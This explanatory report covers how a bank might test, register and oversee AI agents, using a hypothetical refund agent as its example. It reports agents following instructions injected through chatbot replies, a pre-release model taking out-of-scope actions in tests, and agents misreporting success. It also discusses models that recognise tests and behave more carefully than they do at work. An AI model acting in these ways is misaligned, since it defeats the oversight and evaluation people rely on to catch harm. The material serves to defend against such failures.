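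*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment of this kind, built largely at Microsoft. It has 507 tasks from five simulated businesses, including a shop that gives refunds. In the shop, the agent has 33 tools and a 945-word written policy, and a task takes 4.4 actions on average. A program plays the customer, opening with a fixed request and giving other facts only when the agent asks for them. An agent that never asks which of two orders the customer means will probably refund the wrong one. Each attempt starts from the same records in a separate session, so a refund paid in the first attempt doesn't change the task in the second.

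### Ordinary requests, rare ones and attacks

Most of the test requests should resemble what customers usually send. The bank can take past requests, remove the personal details and have employees work out the right answer to each. But a random sample will contain few unusual cases, so the validators have to add more. For refunds, these might include a purchase in a foreign currency, a customer who has died, or a payment system that fails halfway through, leaving it unclear whether the money went out.

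Hostile cases need a different approach because an attacker doesn't pick messages at random. An attacker who finds one message that tricks the agent into paying will send it again. The validators therefore need people who try to break the agent and change tactics after each failed attempt.

IMDA's framework includes two examples from Singapore. In the first, the consultancy Knovel tested whether an assistant at the property company City Developments Limited would reveal information that a user had no right to see. The test covered seven accounts and four areas of the business. Testers logged in with restricted accounts, asked increasingly indirect questions about areas those accounts couldn't access, and compared the answers with those that authorised users received. A bank could run a similar test by logging in as one customer and asking about another's payments.

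In the second, Google and several Singaporean agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent's job was to test other companies' chatbots, so an attacker could set up a chatbot that slipped harmful instructions into its replies. The agent sometimes followed these instructions and opened arbitrary web addresses. The refund agent has the same weakness wherever it reads text from outsiders, including the customer's message and the merchant's description of a payment.

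### Scoring the steps as well as the result

An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, or report success after getting the result wrong. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. Someone who read only the agent's closing message, or checked only that its commands had worked, would have passed these attempts.

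These tests therefore compare the business's records before and after each attempt. Each check scores 1 or 0, and the scores are multiplied together, so failing one check fails the attempt. For a refund, the checks might be that the right customer received the right amount and that nobody else's account changed. The agent earns full marks however it reaches that result. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with customer records, also requires the right actions, with the right details and in the right order.

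An agent that browsed ten other customers' accounts before paying the right person could pass a check of the final records, because reading a record doesn't change it. Strict scoring of steps can fail an agent for looking up the purchase date before the customer's identity, even when either order is safe. A sensible compromise would be to check the result in full and add a few rules about the steps, such as confirming identity before payment and opening no unrelated accounts.

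An agent's written reasoning can help explain a failure. In the Singaporean trial with Google, another agent filled in applications for social assistance, and in a significant number of cases it included personal details the application didn't need. In its logged reasoning, it sometimes treated these details as relevant or assumed it had to pass on everything it had been given. The testers could then write a more specific instruction. However, IMDA cautions that such reasoning may not accurately reflect why an agent acted.

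### Testing beliefs, forecasts and choices separately

Even a full record of an agent's steps may not show why it chose badly. The agent may have misread the situation, or understood it correctly and still picked the wrong response. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, June 2026) proposed testing the agent's understanding and its choice of response separately. It models decisions as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the agent can't see the true state of the world. The agent receives observations, forms a belief (a probability for each possible state), forecasts what will follow, and acts. The framework calls the resulting gain or loss utility.

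For the refund agent, the hidden state might be whether a shop really charged a customer twice. The agent sees two identical payments of £40 and puts the probability of a double charge at 90%. Suppose a wrong refund costs the bank £40 and a wrong refusal costs it £25 in handling the complaint. Refunding then has an expected cost of £4 (10% of £40) and refusing £22.50 (90% of £25), so the agent should refund. But if only 60% of such cases turn out to be double charges, refunding costs £16 on average and refusing £15. The agent chose sensibly given its belief, but the belief was wrong, and better instructions about when to refund would not correct it.

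Dixon tests the agent's beliefs for calibration, which means that events given a probability of 90% should happen about 90% of the time. One measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between each probability and what happened (1 if the state occurred, 0 if it didn't), summed over the possible states and averaged over all decisions. Dixon also compares the agent's forecasts with later outcomes, and its choices with those of a simpler rule. The last test is whether the agent's objective matches what the organisation wants, because an agent told only to minimise complaints could do so perfectly by paying every claim.

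The paper applies the method to an investment agent. Once a month, a language model from OpenAI received market and economic data and gave probabilities for five economic states: an AI boom, a soft landing, an inflation shock, a recession and a crisis. The model didn't recommend trades. Formulas turned its probabilities into expected returns and then into a portfolio of seven US shares, a gold fund and a government bond fund. The market data covered June 2024 to June 2026, and the sample contained 18 decisions.

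The agent's results were fairly good. Its portfolio grew by 15.9% a year, less than the 23.1% from holding all nine assets in equal amounts. But it had the best return relative to risk, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.68 compared with 1.26, and its largest fall from a peak was smaller, at 7.8% compared with 11.8%.

Its beliefs were much worse. On average, it put the probability of a crisis at 55%, although only a third of the periods counted as one, and the probability of an AI boom at 7%, when the actual share was 28%. The portfolio figures alone would have hidden this problem, which is a good argument for testing beliefs separately. The errors also cast some doubt on the good results. An agent that constantly expects a crisis will tend to hold safer assets, so its smaller losses may come more from general pessimism than from good judgement.

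Dixon also removed parts of the agent to see what each contributed. Adding the model's beliefs to the market data raised the Sharpe ratio from 1.60 to 1.68, while feeding the economic data straight into the forecasts lowered it to 1.46. Those differences are small for 18 decisions, and Dixon describes the calibration results as exploratory. Nobody can observe the true economic state, so Dixon inferred it afterwards from market returns, which makes the test of beliefs approximate at best. Two of the comparison portfolios, equal weight and risk parity, have identical figures on every measure, which is odd because the two methods should treat Nvidia shares and government bonds very differently. Dixon doesn't discuss whether the language model had already learned from its training data how markets moved in part of the period.

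The case study covered one type of decision, made once a month. It involved no customers, hostile messages, payment tools, permissions or long sequences of actions. Dixon also designed its agent to state its beliefs as numbers. The refund agent doesn't do this, so the bank would have to make it record a probability before each payment. That would be worth doing, because refunds suit the method better than economic states do. The bank can usually find out later whether a shop charged a customer twice, and it would have thousands of cases to check instead of 18.

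### Success on every attempt

Because agents' results vary from run to run, the validators should repeat each test. In 2024, τ-bench, the airline and retail simulation, introduced a measure for repeated runs, the probability that an agent completes a task on all *k* attempts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts.

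If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for *k* attempts, as *WRIT* (2026) sets it out, is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *c*. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in 18 of 20 runs scores 90% for one attempt, 55% for five and zero for all 20.

Many published results use a much more generous measure, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes the two measures as upper and lower bounds on an agent's performance. The generous measure makes sense for a programmer who can run an agent several times and keep the best answer, but not for a bank, which can't do the same with payments it has already made.

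Li and colleagues ran all 507 of their tasks 20 times with each of 18 models. Some of the results were:

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 performed almost equally on a single attempt, but Astra had more than two and a half times as many tasks that it completed on every attempt. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded would have been even more misleading for Qwen, which solved 89% of the tasks at least once.

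The table also shows that failures cluster in particular tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 20 times in a row on nearly half of the tasks. If it had a 66.5% chance on every attempt at every task, it would almost never do so (0.665 to the power of 20 is about 0.03%). A bank could therefore give an agent authority only over the kinds of request that it handles consistently. But 20 successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability on any one task, because an agent that succeeds 86% of the time would produce such a run about 5% of the time.

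Repeating a test also matters when a bank is choosing between models. In the first round of *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 by five tasks out of 555. A gap that small could easily be luck, so the researchers ran the whole test twice more.

Reliability also falls as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). To get 999 in 1,000 such tasks right, it could make only one error in about 20,000 steps. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them. Real agents sometimes notice a failed look-up and try again, but an early mistake can also lead to several more.

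### How many clean tests are enough?

If an agent shows no faults in testing, how much that proves depends on the number of tests. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all find no fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* tests without a fault, validators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*.

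| Clean tests | Fault rate is below about | Wrong refunds a day still possible, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 |

An agent that passes 3,000 tests without an error, a result many people would find convincing, could still issue 50 wrong refunds a day. To be equally confident that it issues no more than one a day, the bank would need about 150,000 tests without an error.

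With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the refund agent would make three errors on average in 3,000 tests, and it would have only about a 5% chance of making none. A single error in those tests raises the upper limit to about 0.16%, or 79 wrong refunds a day. If the developers fix that error, they can't count the other 2,999 tests as evidence for the new version, because those results came from the old one.

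The rule of three also depends on validators choosing varied tests. Running 300 requests ten times each measures how consistently the agent handles those requests, but it doesn't amount to 3,000 independent tests, because the agent may fail on a kind of request that isn't among the 300.

A random sample may contain too few rare requests to test them well. If one request in 200 involves a foreign currency, the agent will receive about 250 of them a day, but a random sample of 3,000 will contain only about 15. Fifteen clean results are consistent with a fault rate of up to 18%, which would mean 45 wrong foreign-currency refunds a day. Another 285 foreign-currency tests, all clean, would lower that limit to about 1%, or two or three wrong refunds a day. When mistakes in a small group are likely or costly, adding tests of that group is much more efficient than enlarging the random sample.

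### Why test results may not carry over

All of these figures apply to the conditions of the test. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the customer always cooperates and never changes their request. Real customers sometimes misremember dates, get angry, or ask for something else halfway through. Good performance in the simulation therefore shows only that an agent can do the job when the customer is cooperative.

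Test conditions can also be harsher than real ones. The UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off took serious out-of-scope actions in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web's report on government tests, 2026).

A harder problem is that the agent may recognise the test, because artificial environments contain many clues. The simulated shop's database has only 86 rows across 22 tables, and any agent that searched it could notice that this is too few for a real shop. A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would at work. This could happen without any intent to deceive, if its training rewarded careful behaviour in situations that looked like tests.

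An agent that makes fewer errors when it recognises a test could make its error rate look much lower than it is. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 of every 100 live requests but none when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. In 3,000 tests, it would work normally on only 300 and make about three errors. The validators would estimate an error rate of 0.1%, or 50 wrong refunds a day, when the true rate was 1%, or 500 a day. If the agent recognised every test, they would find no errors, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

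The bank can make tests harder to recognise by using disguised real requests and a full-sized copy of its database. It can also compare the agent's error rates on live requests and similar test requests. If the agent makes far more mistakes on the live ones, the tests were too easy or the agent behaved differently in them, and either way the bank shouldn't rely on the test results. The bank can only make this comparison once the agent has started to handle live requests, which is one reason to give it authority gradually.

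### Limits on what the agent may do

Before an agent is given authority, validators decide what it may not do, whatever its test results. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, calculate an agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and its "blast radius", meaning how far it spreads. Testing estimates the probability, and limits on what the agent may do can reduce the severity and the spread.

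The bank's agent could pass 3,000 tests without an error and still issue 50 wrong refunds a day. If software blocks every refund above £200, those 50 refunds can't cost the bank more than £10,000. Without a cap, the test results don't limit the loss, because one refund with a misplaced decimal point could exceed all the other wrong refunds combined.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that when harm can't be undone, neither detection nor later correction can replace prevention. They prove this in a mathematical model that assumes a reviewer can't stop the harmful action in time. The conclusion follows fairly directly from that assumption, and the paper's numbers are only illustrative, but the assumption fits some payments well. The bank can usually recover a mistaken refund to a customer's own card by charging the card again, but money sent to an unfamiliar outside account may be gone within minutes.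 It would be sensible to let the agent refund customers' own cards but give it no tool for sending money to unfamiliar accounts.

### A trial without authority, then a staged release

In a trial without authority, the agent receives live requests and decides what it would do, but the payments it orders are not made. The bank's employees or existing system still handle the refunds. Because the requests are real, they include mistakes and odd wording that no tester would have thought of, and the agent is less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

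At 50,000 requests a day, the bank would have 150,000 cases in three days. Checking whether every decision was right would take 5,000 hours at two minutes each. The bank could start with the cases where the agent and the existing process disagreed. If those were 2% of the total, there would be 3,000 to check, which would take 100 hours. Checking only these cases would miss any where both made the same mistake, so the validators should also check a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

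Even then, the trial can't show how customers would respond to the agent. If the agent would have asked for a receipt but the employee paid the refund immediately, nobody learns what the agent would have done with the receipt. The trial also can't show whether customers would discover that a certain phrase gets them a refund, because none of them is dealing with the agent yet.

The bank can learn these things only by letting the agent pay some refunds. IMDA recommends a gradual release, in which an organisation restricts who can use an agent, which tools it has or which systems it can reach. When Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, introduced two AI coding assistants in October 2025, it at first let only its own employees use them, only on non-critical systems and without connections to external tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a controlled way to connect to approved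 tools. It then began extending access to developers in other agencies, with outside contractors to follow.

The refund agent could begin with 500 refunds a day, chosen at random from those of £50 or less. Employees could check them all in about 17 hours of work a day. If the agent kept to its error rate of 1 in 1,000, they would find one error every two days or so. If its real rate were 1 in 100, they would find about five a day and know within the first week that something was wrong. Those errors would cost the bank at most £250 a day.

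The bank should write down in advance what the agent must achieve before it moves to the next stage, as it did with the pass marks for the tests. Six days at 500 refunds a day give 3,000 checked cases, enough to judge whether the agent is performing roughly as it did in testing. These cases cover only small refunds, so larger ones need their own stage. Random selection also matters, because if the first stage contained only the simplest requests, a low error rate would be weak evidence of how the agent will handle the rest.

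## What should a register of agents record, and how is it kept complete?

Once the refund agent starts paying customers, people who had no part in approving it will need to look it up in the bank's register. An auditor may want its latest test report, and an engineer on the night shift may need to shut it down. It is fairly easy to decide what the register should record, but much harder to make sure it includes every agent.

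### The refund agent's entry

A full entry for the hypothetical refund agent might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What it lets an overseer do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of card refunds, by name, and a deputy | Hold one person to account for the agent |
| Purpose | Pay valid refunds on card purchases | Notice when the agent does other work |
| Provider and model version | Outside provider, version 4.2 | Find every agent that a change to this version affects |
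| Instructions | Version 17 of the refund policy, with its hash | Confirm that the agent is running on the approved text |
| Tools | Transaction look-up, refund payment | See what the agent could do at worst |
| Credentials | Two service accounts that no other agent uses | Withdraw its access without stopping anything else |
| Data | Card transactions, customers' messages, notes on earlier requests | Work out whom a leak or a faulty record could affect |
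| Spending limits | £200 a refund, £2.5 million a day | Calculate the largest possible loss |
| Connected agents | Calls none; the fraud-flagging agent reads its records | Warn the fraud agent's owner when refunds go wrong |
| Risk tier | Tier 2 | Decide how strictly to test and monitor it |
| Last validation | 3 November 2026, with the report and any conditions | Check which configuration passed, and when |
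| Who may stop it | The owner, the deputy and the payments duty manager | Get it stopped at 3 a.m. |

The bank needs both spending limits. The £200 cap prevents a single very large refund, but 50,000 refunds of £200 would still cost £10 million. The daily limit keeps the loss to £2.5 million.

Separate credentials are important in an emergency. If the refund agent shared an account with an agent that corrects bank charges, an engineer who withdrew the account's access would stop both. The engineer also couldn't tell from the payment log which agent had made a particular payment.

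The hash in the instructions field is a short code that a program calculates from the text, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose comparing the registered hash with the hash of the instructions that the agent is actually using, and suspending the agent if they differ. By default, they run this check on every run for agents in the top risk tier, daily for the middle tier and weekly for the lowest. A daily check would be too slow for the refund agent, which could pay 50,000 customers under unapproved instructions before anyone noticed. Comparing hashes takes very little computation, so the bank might as well do it on every run.

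Most registers are lists that somebody updates after agents are already running. Narayanan and Nagaraj instead propose *Inventory-as-Code*, in which software checks the register before starting an agent and refuses if the agent has no valid entry. This gives staff a good reason to register their agents, because unregistered ones won't run. However, a wrong entry can stop an agent that works properly, and a failure of the register could stop all of them, so the bank would need a backup copy and someone with authority to correct entries quickly.

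### Three agents in three tiers

A bank with hundreds of agents can't examine them all equally closely, so it sorts them into risk tiers. An agent's tier should depend on how much it does without a person (autonomy), whether the bank can undo its actions (reversibility), and how many customers or systems it can affect before somebody stops it (reach).

Narayanan and Nagaraj turn similar considerations into a score:

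*R* = 0.6 × (*I* × *A*) + 0.4 × *T*

*I* is the greatest harm that a wrong action could do, from 1 to 10. *A* is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). *T* is the total weight of the agent's tools. A tool counts for 0.5 if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads outside data, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. The maximum for *T* is 20, so the highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in tier 1, the strictest, and those below 15.2 are in tier 3.

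The table applies the score to the refund agent and two other invented agents. One answers employees' questions from the bank's manuals, and the other pays suppliers' invoices. The impact scores are 7 for the refund agent, 1 for the manuals agent and 10 for the invoice agent.

| Agent | Autonomy | Reversibility | Reach | Score | Sensible tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals assistant | 5 | Changes nothing | 3,000 employees | 3.2 | 3 |
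| Refund agent | 4 | Usually reversible | 50,000 customers a day | 18.0 | 2 |
| Invoice agent | 4 | Often irreversible | 400 suppliers a day | 26.2 | 1 |

The score alone would put the invoice agent in tier 2 with the refund agent, even though the bank might never recover a payment to the wrong outside account. Replacing a reversible tool with an irreversible one adds only one point to the score. This is hard to reconcile with Nagaraj and Lee's argument that detection and correction can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible, and the two papers share an author. A simple fix is to put an agent in tier 1, whatever its score, if it can take a seriously harmful, irreversible action without approval.

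The limit on *T* prevents an agent from reaching a high tier just because it has many harmless tools. One of the 17 agents in Narayanan and Nagaraj's example indexes documents with 60 read-only tools. Without the limit or weights, its points would add up to 32, but the formula gives it 9.2, which puts it in tier 3. However, their claim that the number of tools alone can never raise an agent's tier is too strong. An agent with an impact of 7 and an autonomy of 3 scores 12.6 before its tools are included, and 14 read-only tools would lift it into tier 2. In their example, seven of the ten agents in the top two tiers would be a tier lower without their tools.

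The formula also has no separate term for reach, so whoever scores the impact has to include it in that score. For example, the refund agent could reasonably have a lower impact score during a trial with 500 small refunds a day than at full volume.

The tier determines how much testing an agent gets. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's proposal, a tier 1 agent has to withstand hostile instructions and extreme values in every tool setting, and validators collect at least 500 samples of its reasoning. A tier 3 agent needs only a check on its outputs. The owner sets the impact score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. An owner who wants less testing and a quicker launch has an incentive to score the impact low, so it would be safer for the validators to set the score.

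### Agents that exist for seconds

The bank's software might start a new copy of the refund agent for each request and delete it once the customer has an answer. Registering every copy would add 50,000 entries a day, nearly all of them for agents that no longer exist. It makes more sense to register the *type*, meaning the approved combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions, and to log each *instance*, or running copy. An overseer can then use the register to see whether refund agents may pay without approval, and the log to see which copy paid a customer and why.

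Narayanan and Nagaraj say such a log should record, for each run, the agent's identifier, the time, a hash of the input, the agent's written reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned, and the final output. Any edit to earlier records should leave a trace, and validators should be able to read the log without asking the business unit. They suggest keeping it as long as the bank's other model-risk records, typically seven years. For the refund agent, that would be about 128 million runs. Many would contain customers' personal details, so the bank would also have to restrict who can read them.

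Registering only the type works as long as the copies are the same. If some copies keep their own memories of customers, they may start to behave differently, and approval of the type is then weaker evidence of how each one behaves. A workable rule is to give a copy its own entry if it persists after its task ends or if its instructions, tools or permissions differ from those of the approved type.

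Some agents divide a job into parts and create other agents to do them, writing the new agents' instructions as they go. The bank can't register these helpers in advance, but it can register the parent's authority to create them. The entry would state which tools a helper may have, how many can exist at once and whether helpers can create helpers of their own. The last permission matters a great deal because if one agent creates ten helpers, each of them creates ten more, and each of those creates another ten, the bank has 1,110 new agents.

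Helpers should also share their parent's spending limits. Otherwise a refund agent that can't pay more than £200 could pay £1,000 by having five helpers pay £200 each.

### Purchased and staff-built agents

A bank often knows least about the agents inside software it bought. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms about their AI systems in 2026. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of those they considered highly material. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and contractual arrangements.

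The bank may not know the model version or instructions of an agent it has purchased. It should enter "unknown" in those fields instead of leaving them blank, so that an overseer can count the unknowns and press suppliers for answers. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA recommends considering stronger contractual rights to notice of model updates. It also advises firms to map the AI that their service providers depend on. An agent can otherwise reach the bank without anyone there choosing it, for example when a supplier adds one to customer-service software the bank already uses.

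Agents built by staff are easier to inspect but far more numerous. If 20,000 employees each built one agent and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each entry, the first round would take more than 3,300 hours. The platform used to build the agents could fill in most of each entry and ask the employee only for the purpose and an owner. Reviewers would then focus on agents that can change records, contact customers or spend money. Entries should also expire unless the owner renews them. Otherwise, an agent built for a weekly report might keep running for years after the employee who built it leaves, with access to customers' data.

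A long registration form can make a register less complete. If registering a harmless agent takes two days, employees will be tempted to describe it as a spreadsheet macro or build it where the bank can't see it.

### Looking for unregistered agents

No single search finds every agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose scanning the configuration files that agents run from. Each file lists an agent's model, tools and instructions, and the other agents it depends on. The scan runs whenever someone changes a file and at regular intervals. If an agent depends on something that isn't in the register, the system flags it for human review before validation. The scan works well for teams that keep their files in the bank's central store, but it won't find an agent that an employee built on a laptop or one that runs on a supplier's computers.

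The bank can also find agents through their credentials. Its security staff list every account and access key that belongs to software, and ask what is using each one. This is a good way to find agents that can do real damage, since an agent generally needs access to something before it can change it. But it can miss an agent that uses an employee's login, because the agent looks like that employee. It can also mistake ten agents that share one key for a single program, or miss a supplier's agent that acts through the supplier's general access to the bank's systems.

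Network logs would help find some of the agents that run under employees' logins, because they show which of the bank's computers connect to AI providers. They are less useful for distinguishing agents from chatbots, since both send text to the same address. They also miss models that run on the bank's own machines and agents that suppliers run elsewhere.

Purchasing records, such as contracts, invoices and employees' expense claims, can reveal an AI subscription that never went through the technology department. But they won't reveal a free trial, an agent that staff built with tools the bank already owned, or a feature that a supplier added at no extra charge.

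Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many agents both have missed. Suppose a review of credentials finds 300 agents, a search of network logs finds 200, and 150 appear on both lists. The credentials review found 150 of the 200 agents in the logs, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all agents, the total is about 400 (300 / 0.75). The two searches found 350 different agents, so both missed about 50.

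This method, which ecologists use to count animals, assumes that the two searches are independent, but they probably aren't. Both are likely to find an agent on the bank's official platform, and both may miss one on an employee's personal laptop. The true total would then be more than 400, for the same reason that two checkers with similar blind spots miss more errors than their separate results suggest.

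Auditors can also work backwards from actions. They might choose 300 automated changes to customer accounts at random and try to trace each one to a registered agent or another known program. If they can trace all 300, the rule of three implies that unregistered agents make fewer than about 1% of such changes. But busy agents dominate such a sample, so it would almost certainly miss an unregistered agent that acts once a month.

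The bank should also check the register for agents that nobody uses any more, because their entries may have live credentials attached that an attacker could use.

### What UK firms report

Legal 500 reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed agents. Most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. The firms that took part may not represent the whole sector. Firms can report only the agents they know about, so the figures depend partly on how complete the firms' records are, which the figures don't measure.

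The survey found that controls on data risk before deployment were more common than monitoring and review afterwards. In a firm that focuses on controls before deployment, a register could easily be accurate when an agent launches but wrong six months later, after the agent has been given two more tools and no longer has an owner.

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, gives examples of what the regulator had seen firms do well and badly. It contains 20 brief case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA publication covers AI that firms build, buy, receive inside other systems or give to staff to support decisions. This broad scope is useful for a register, because a bank that listed only the agents its own engineers had built would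 miss most of the hard cases.

Poor oversight and approval practices make incomplete registers more likely. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), the FCA found that some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for overseeing them. Some also lacked a formal process for testing, challenging and approving AI uses, which left gaps in their documentation. Approval is the natural time to create a register entry, so a firm without an approval process has to find its agents afterwards, using the searches described above.

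### Mapping which agents depend on which

The bank needs a map as well as a complete list of agents to see how a fault in one agent could affect the others. The map should have an arrow from each agent to every agent that calls it or uses its output. For example, an arrow would run from the refund agent to the fraud-flagging agent, which reads the refund agent's records.

Narayanan and Nagaraj use this map to apply a strict rule. When an agent fails its validation, the software blocks every agent downstream of it, however many steps away. In a simulation of 17 bank agents with 15 connections, they made the agent that executes trades fail. The software blocked six other agents and left ten running. It blocked two of the six even though they had a second source that was working properly.

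That outcome was certain because the rule blocks everything downstream by definition. The simulation used synthetic data and no language model. It shows that the program applies the rule correctly, but not that the rule is a good one.

The rule is also open to doubt because the blocked agents included one that monitored trading positions against their limits and another that sent alerts when traders broke them. The software would have stopped both just as the bank learned that its trading agent was faulty. A better design would let the owner of each connection decide beforehand whether a failure should block the next agent, switch it to another source of data or only warn its users. A bank could still block by default, because someone has to make and justify each exception.

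The map must also allow for loops, since two agents may check each other's work repeatedly. Narayanan and Nagaraj treat each repetition as a separate point on the map and record a maximum number of repetitions. However, the map is unreliable if arrows are missing or wrong. If nobody declares that the fraud agent reads refund records, for example, the software will leave that agent running on false information.

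### When many agents share one model

In that simulation, three other high-risk agents kept running because none of them depended on the failed one. But if all 17 agents used the same language model and a fault in it had caused the failure, those three would have had the same fault, and a map of connections between agents would still have shown them as safe. The bank should therefore also map shared models, tools, data sources and credential templates, with arrows to every agent that uses them.

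Banks normally reduce risk by spreading it, since a thousand small loans are safer than one large one as long as borrowers default for different reasons. Nagaraj and Lee show mathematically that when agents share a model, losses in the worst cases have a minimum that adding more agents doesn't lower.

As a simplified example, suppose a bank has 100 agents, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, an average of one agent fails per day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If every failure comes from a model they all share, all 100 agents fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. The average is still one failure per day, so a bank that looked only at the average would miss the difference.

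Most real cases would be somewhere in between. If *p* is each agent's chance of failing, *r* is the correlation between any two agents' failures and *n* is the number of agents, the variance of the share that fail is

*p*(1 − *p*) × [*r* + (1 − *r*) / *n*]

When failures are independent, *r* is zero, and going from 100 agents to 10,000 cuts the standard deviation from 1 percentage point to 0.1. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation stays at about 4.5 percentage points, because the first term in the brackets doesn't shrink as *n* grows.

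Faults can also spread from agent to agent. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a fault dies out on one side of a threshold and can spread through much of the system on the other. The threshold depends on how the agents are connected. Dividing agents into separate groups helps contain faults, but it doesn't reduce the minimum risk that comes from all the groups sharing an AI model. Separation may also fail if a compromised agent can influence others through ordinary messages, so the map should show which agents exchange messages as well as which exchange data.

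Deliberate attacks make the problem worse. If an attacker can use one weakness against every agent built on a model, the potential gain grows with the number of agents, while finding the weakness takes about the same effort. This makes a widely used model a more attractive target than a rare one.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the financial system should limit its dependence on any single AI model before something goes wrong. Their results are proofs about mathematical models, and they describe fitting those models to data from real deployments as the main unsolved problem. A bank can rely on the general point that the effects of a common cause don't average out, but it can't use the paper to decide how many AI models it needs.

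If the bank used several models, it would have to validate each one, and its staff would know each of them less well. The benefit may also be small, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. A second model is more useful as a backup. If a provider withdraws a model or its servers fail, an agent that has already passed its tests on another provider's model can take over, even if both models would have misjudged the same refunds.

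The FCA expects firms to know how far they rely on a single model or supplier and to have fallback options, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). With a good register, the bank could measure its reliance on each model by adding up the spending limits of all the agents that use it. If the refund agent and 30 others share one model and can together pay out £20 million a day, a fault in that model puts up to that amount at risk each day, although no single agent's entry would show so high a figure.

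## When does an approval have to be renewed?

According to the register, the refund agent was last validated on 3 November 2026. If the bank reviewed every agent once a year, it would next examine this one in November 2027. Suppose the provider's update that raises the error rate to 1 in 100 arrives at a random time between those dates, and nobody is monitoring the results. On average, the agent would run for another six months before the review and issue about 91,000 wrong refunds, worth £3.65 million.

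Yearly reviews suited credit scores better than they suit agents, because borrowers' behaviour usually changes slowly and the full results took two years to arrive anyway. Even so, supervisors have been moving away from fixed review schedules. The OCC (2025) told community banks that its guidance didn't require them to validate models annually, and in 2026 the Federal Reserve dropped its fixed annual review. The OCC has gone further for agents. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that the OCC, in its new framework for examiners, recognises that validating a system once may not be enough when model updates, prompts or third parties can change its behaviour.

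Most revalidations should start because something has changed. A yearly review is still useful as a backstop, because it may catch changes that nobody recorded.

### Which changes matter

The bank's validators approved a particular agent for a particular job. Changes to either can void the approval, but not all changes require the same response.

| Change | Example for the refund agent | Response |
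|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider replaces version 4.2 with 4.3 | Full revalidation |
| Added tool | The agent can now issue shopping vouchers | Full revalidation |
| Wider permissions | The cap rises from £200 to £500 | Full revalidation |
| New users | Business customers start sending requests | Full revalidation |
| Edited instructions | The bank rewords a rule without changing who is owed money | Repeat tests |
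| Accumulated memory | The agent has six more months of notes on customers | Repeat tests, on a schedule |
| Changed environment | A card network describes payments in a new format | Repeat tests |
| New owner or tighter limit | The cap falls to £150 | Note in the register |

The bank needs a full revalidation when the agent gets a new model, can do something new, or deals with people it wasn't tested on. A fixed set of repeat tests is enough when the agent's powers are the same but it might use them differently. A note will do when the change can't plausibly make the agent's decisions worse.

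Some changes belong in a stricter class than they first appear to. If the bank extends the refund period from 30 days to 60, it edits only one line of instructions, but many of the expected answers in its tests become wrong, so the agent needs a full revalidation. The validators should classify each change, rather than the owner, who would usually prefer the quicker option.

Narayanan and Nagaraj would require an agent to repeat its whole validation after any change to its instructions. This seems excessive for a spelling correction, and it would discourage staff from improving unclear instructions. But nobody can tell how a language model will respond to an edit just by reading it, so even a reworded rule should be tested.

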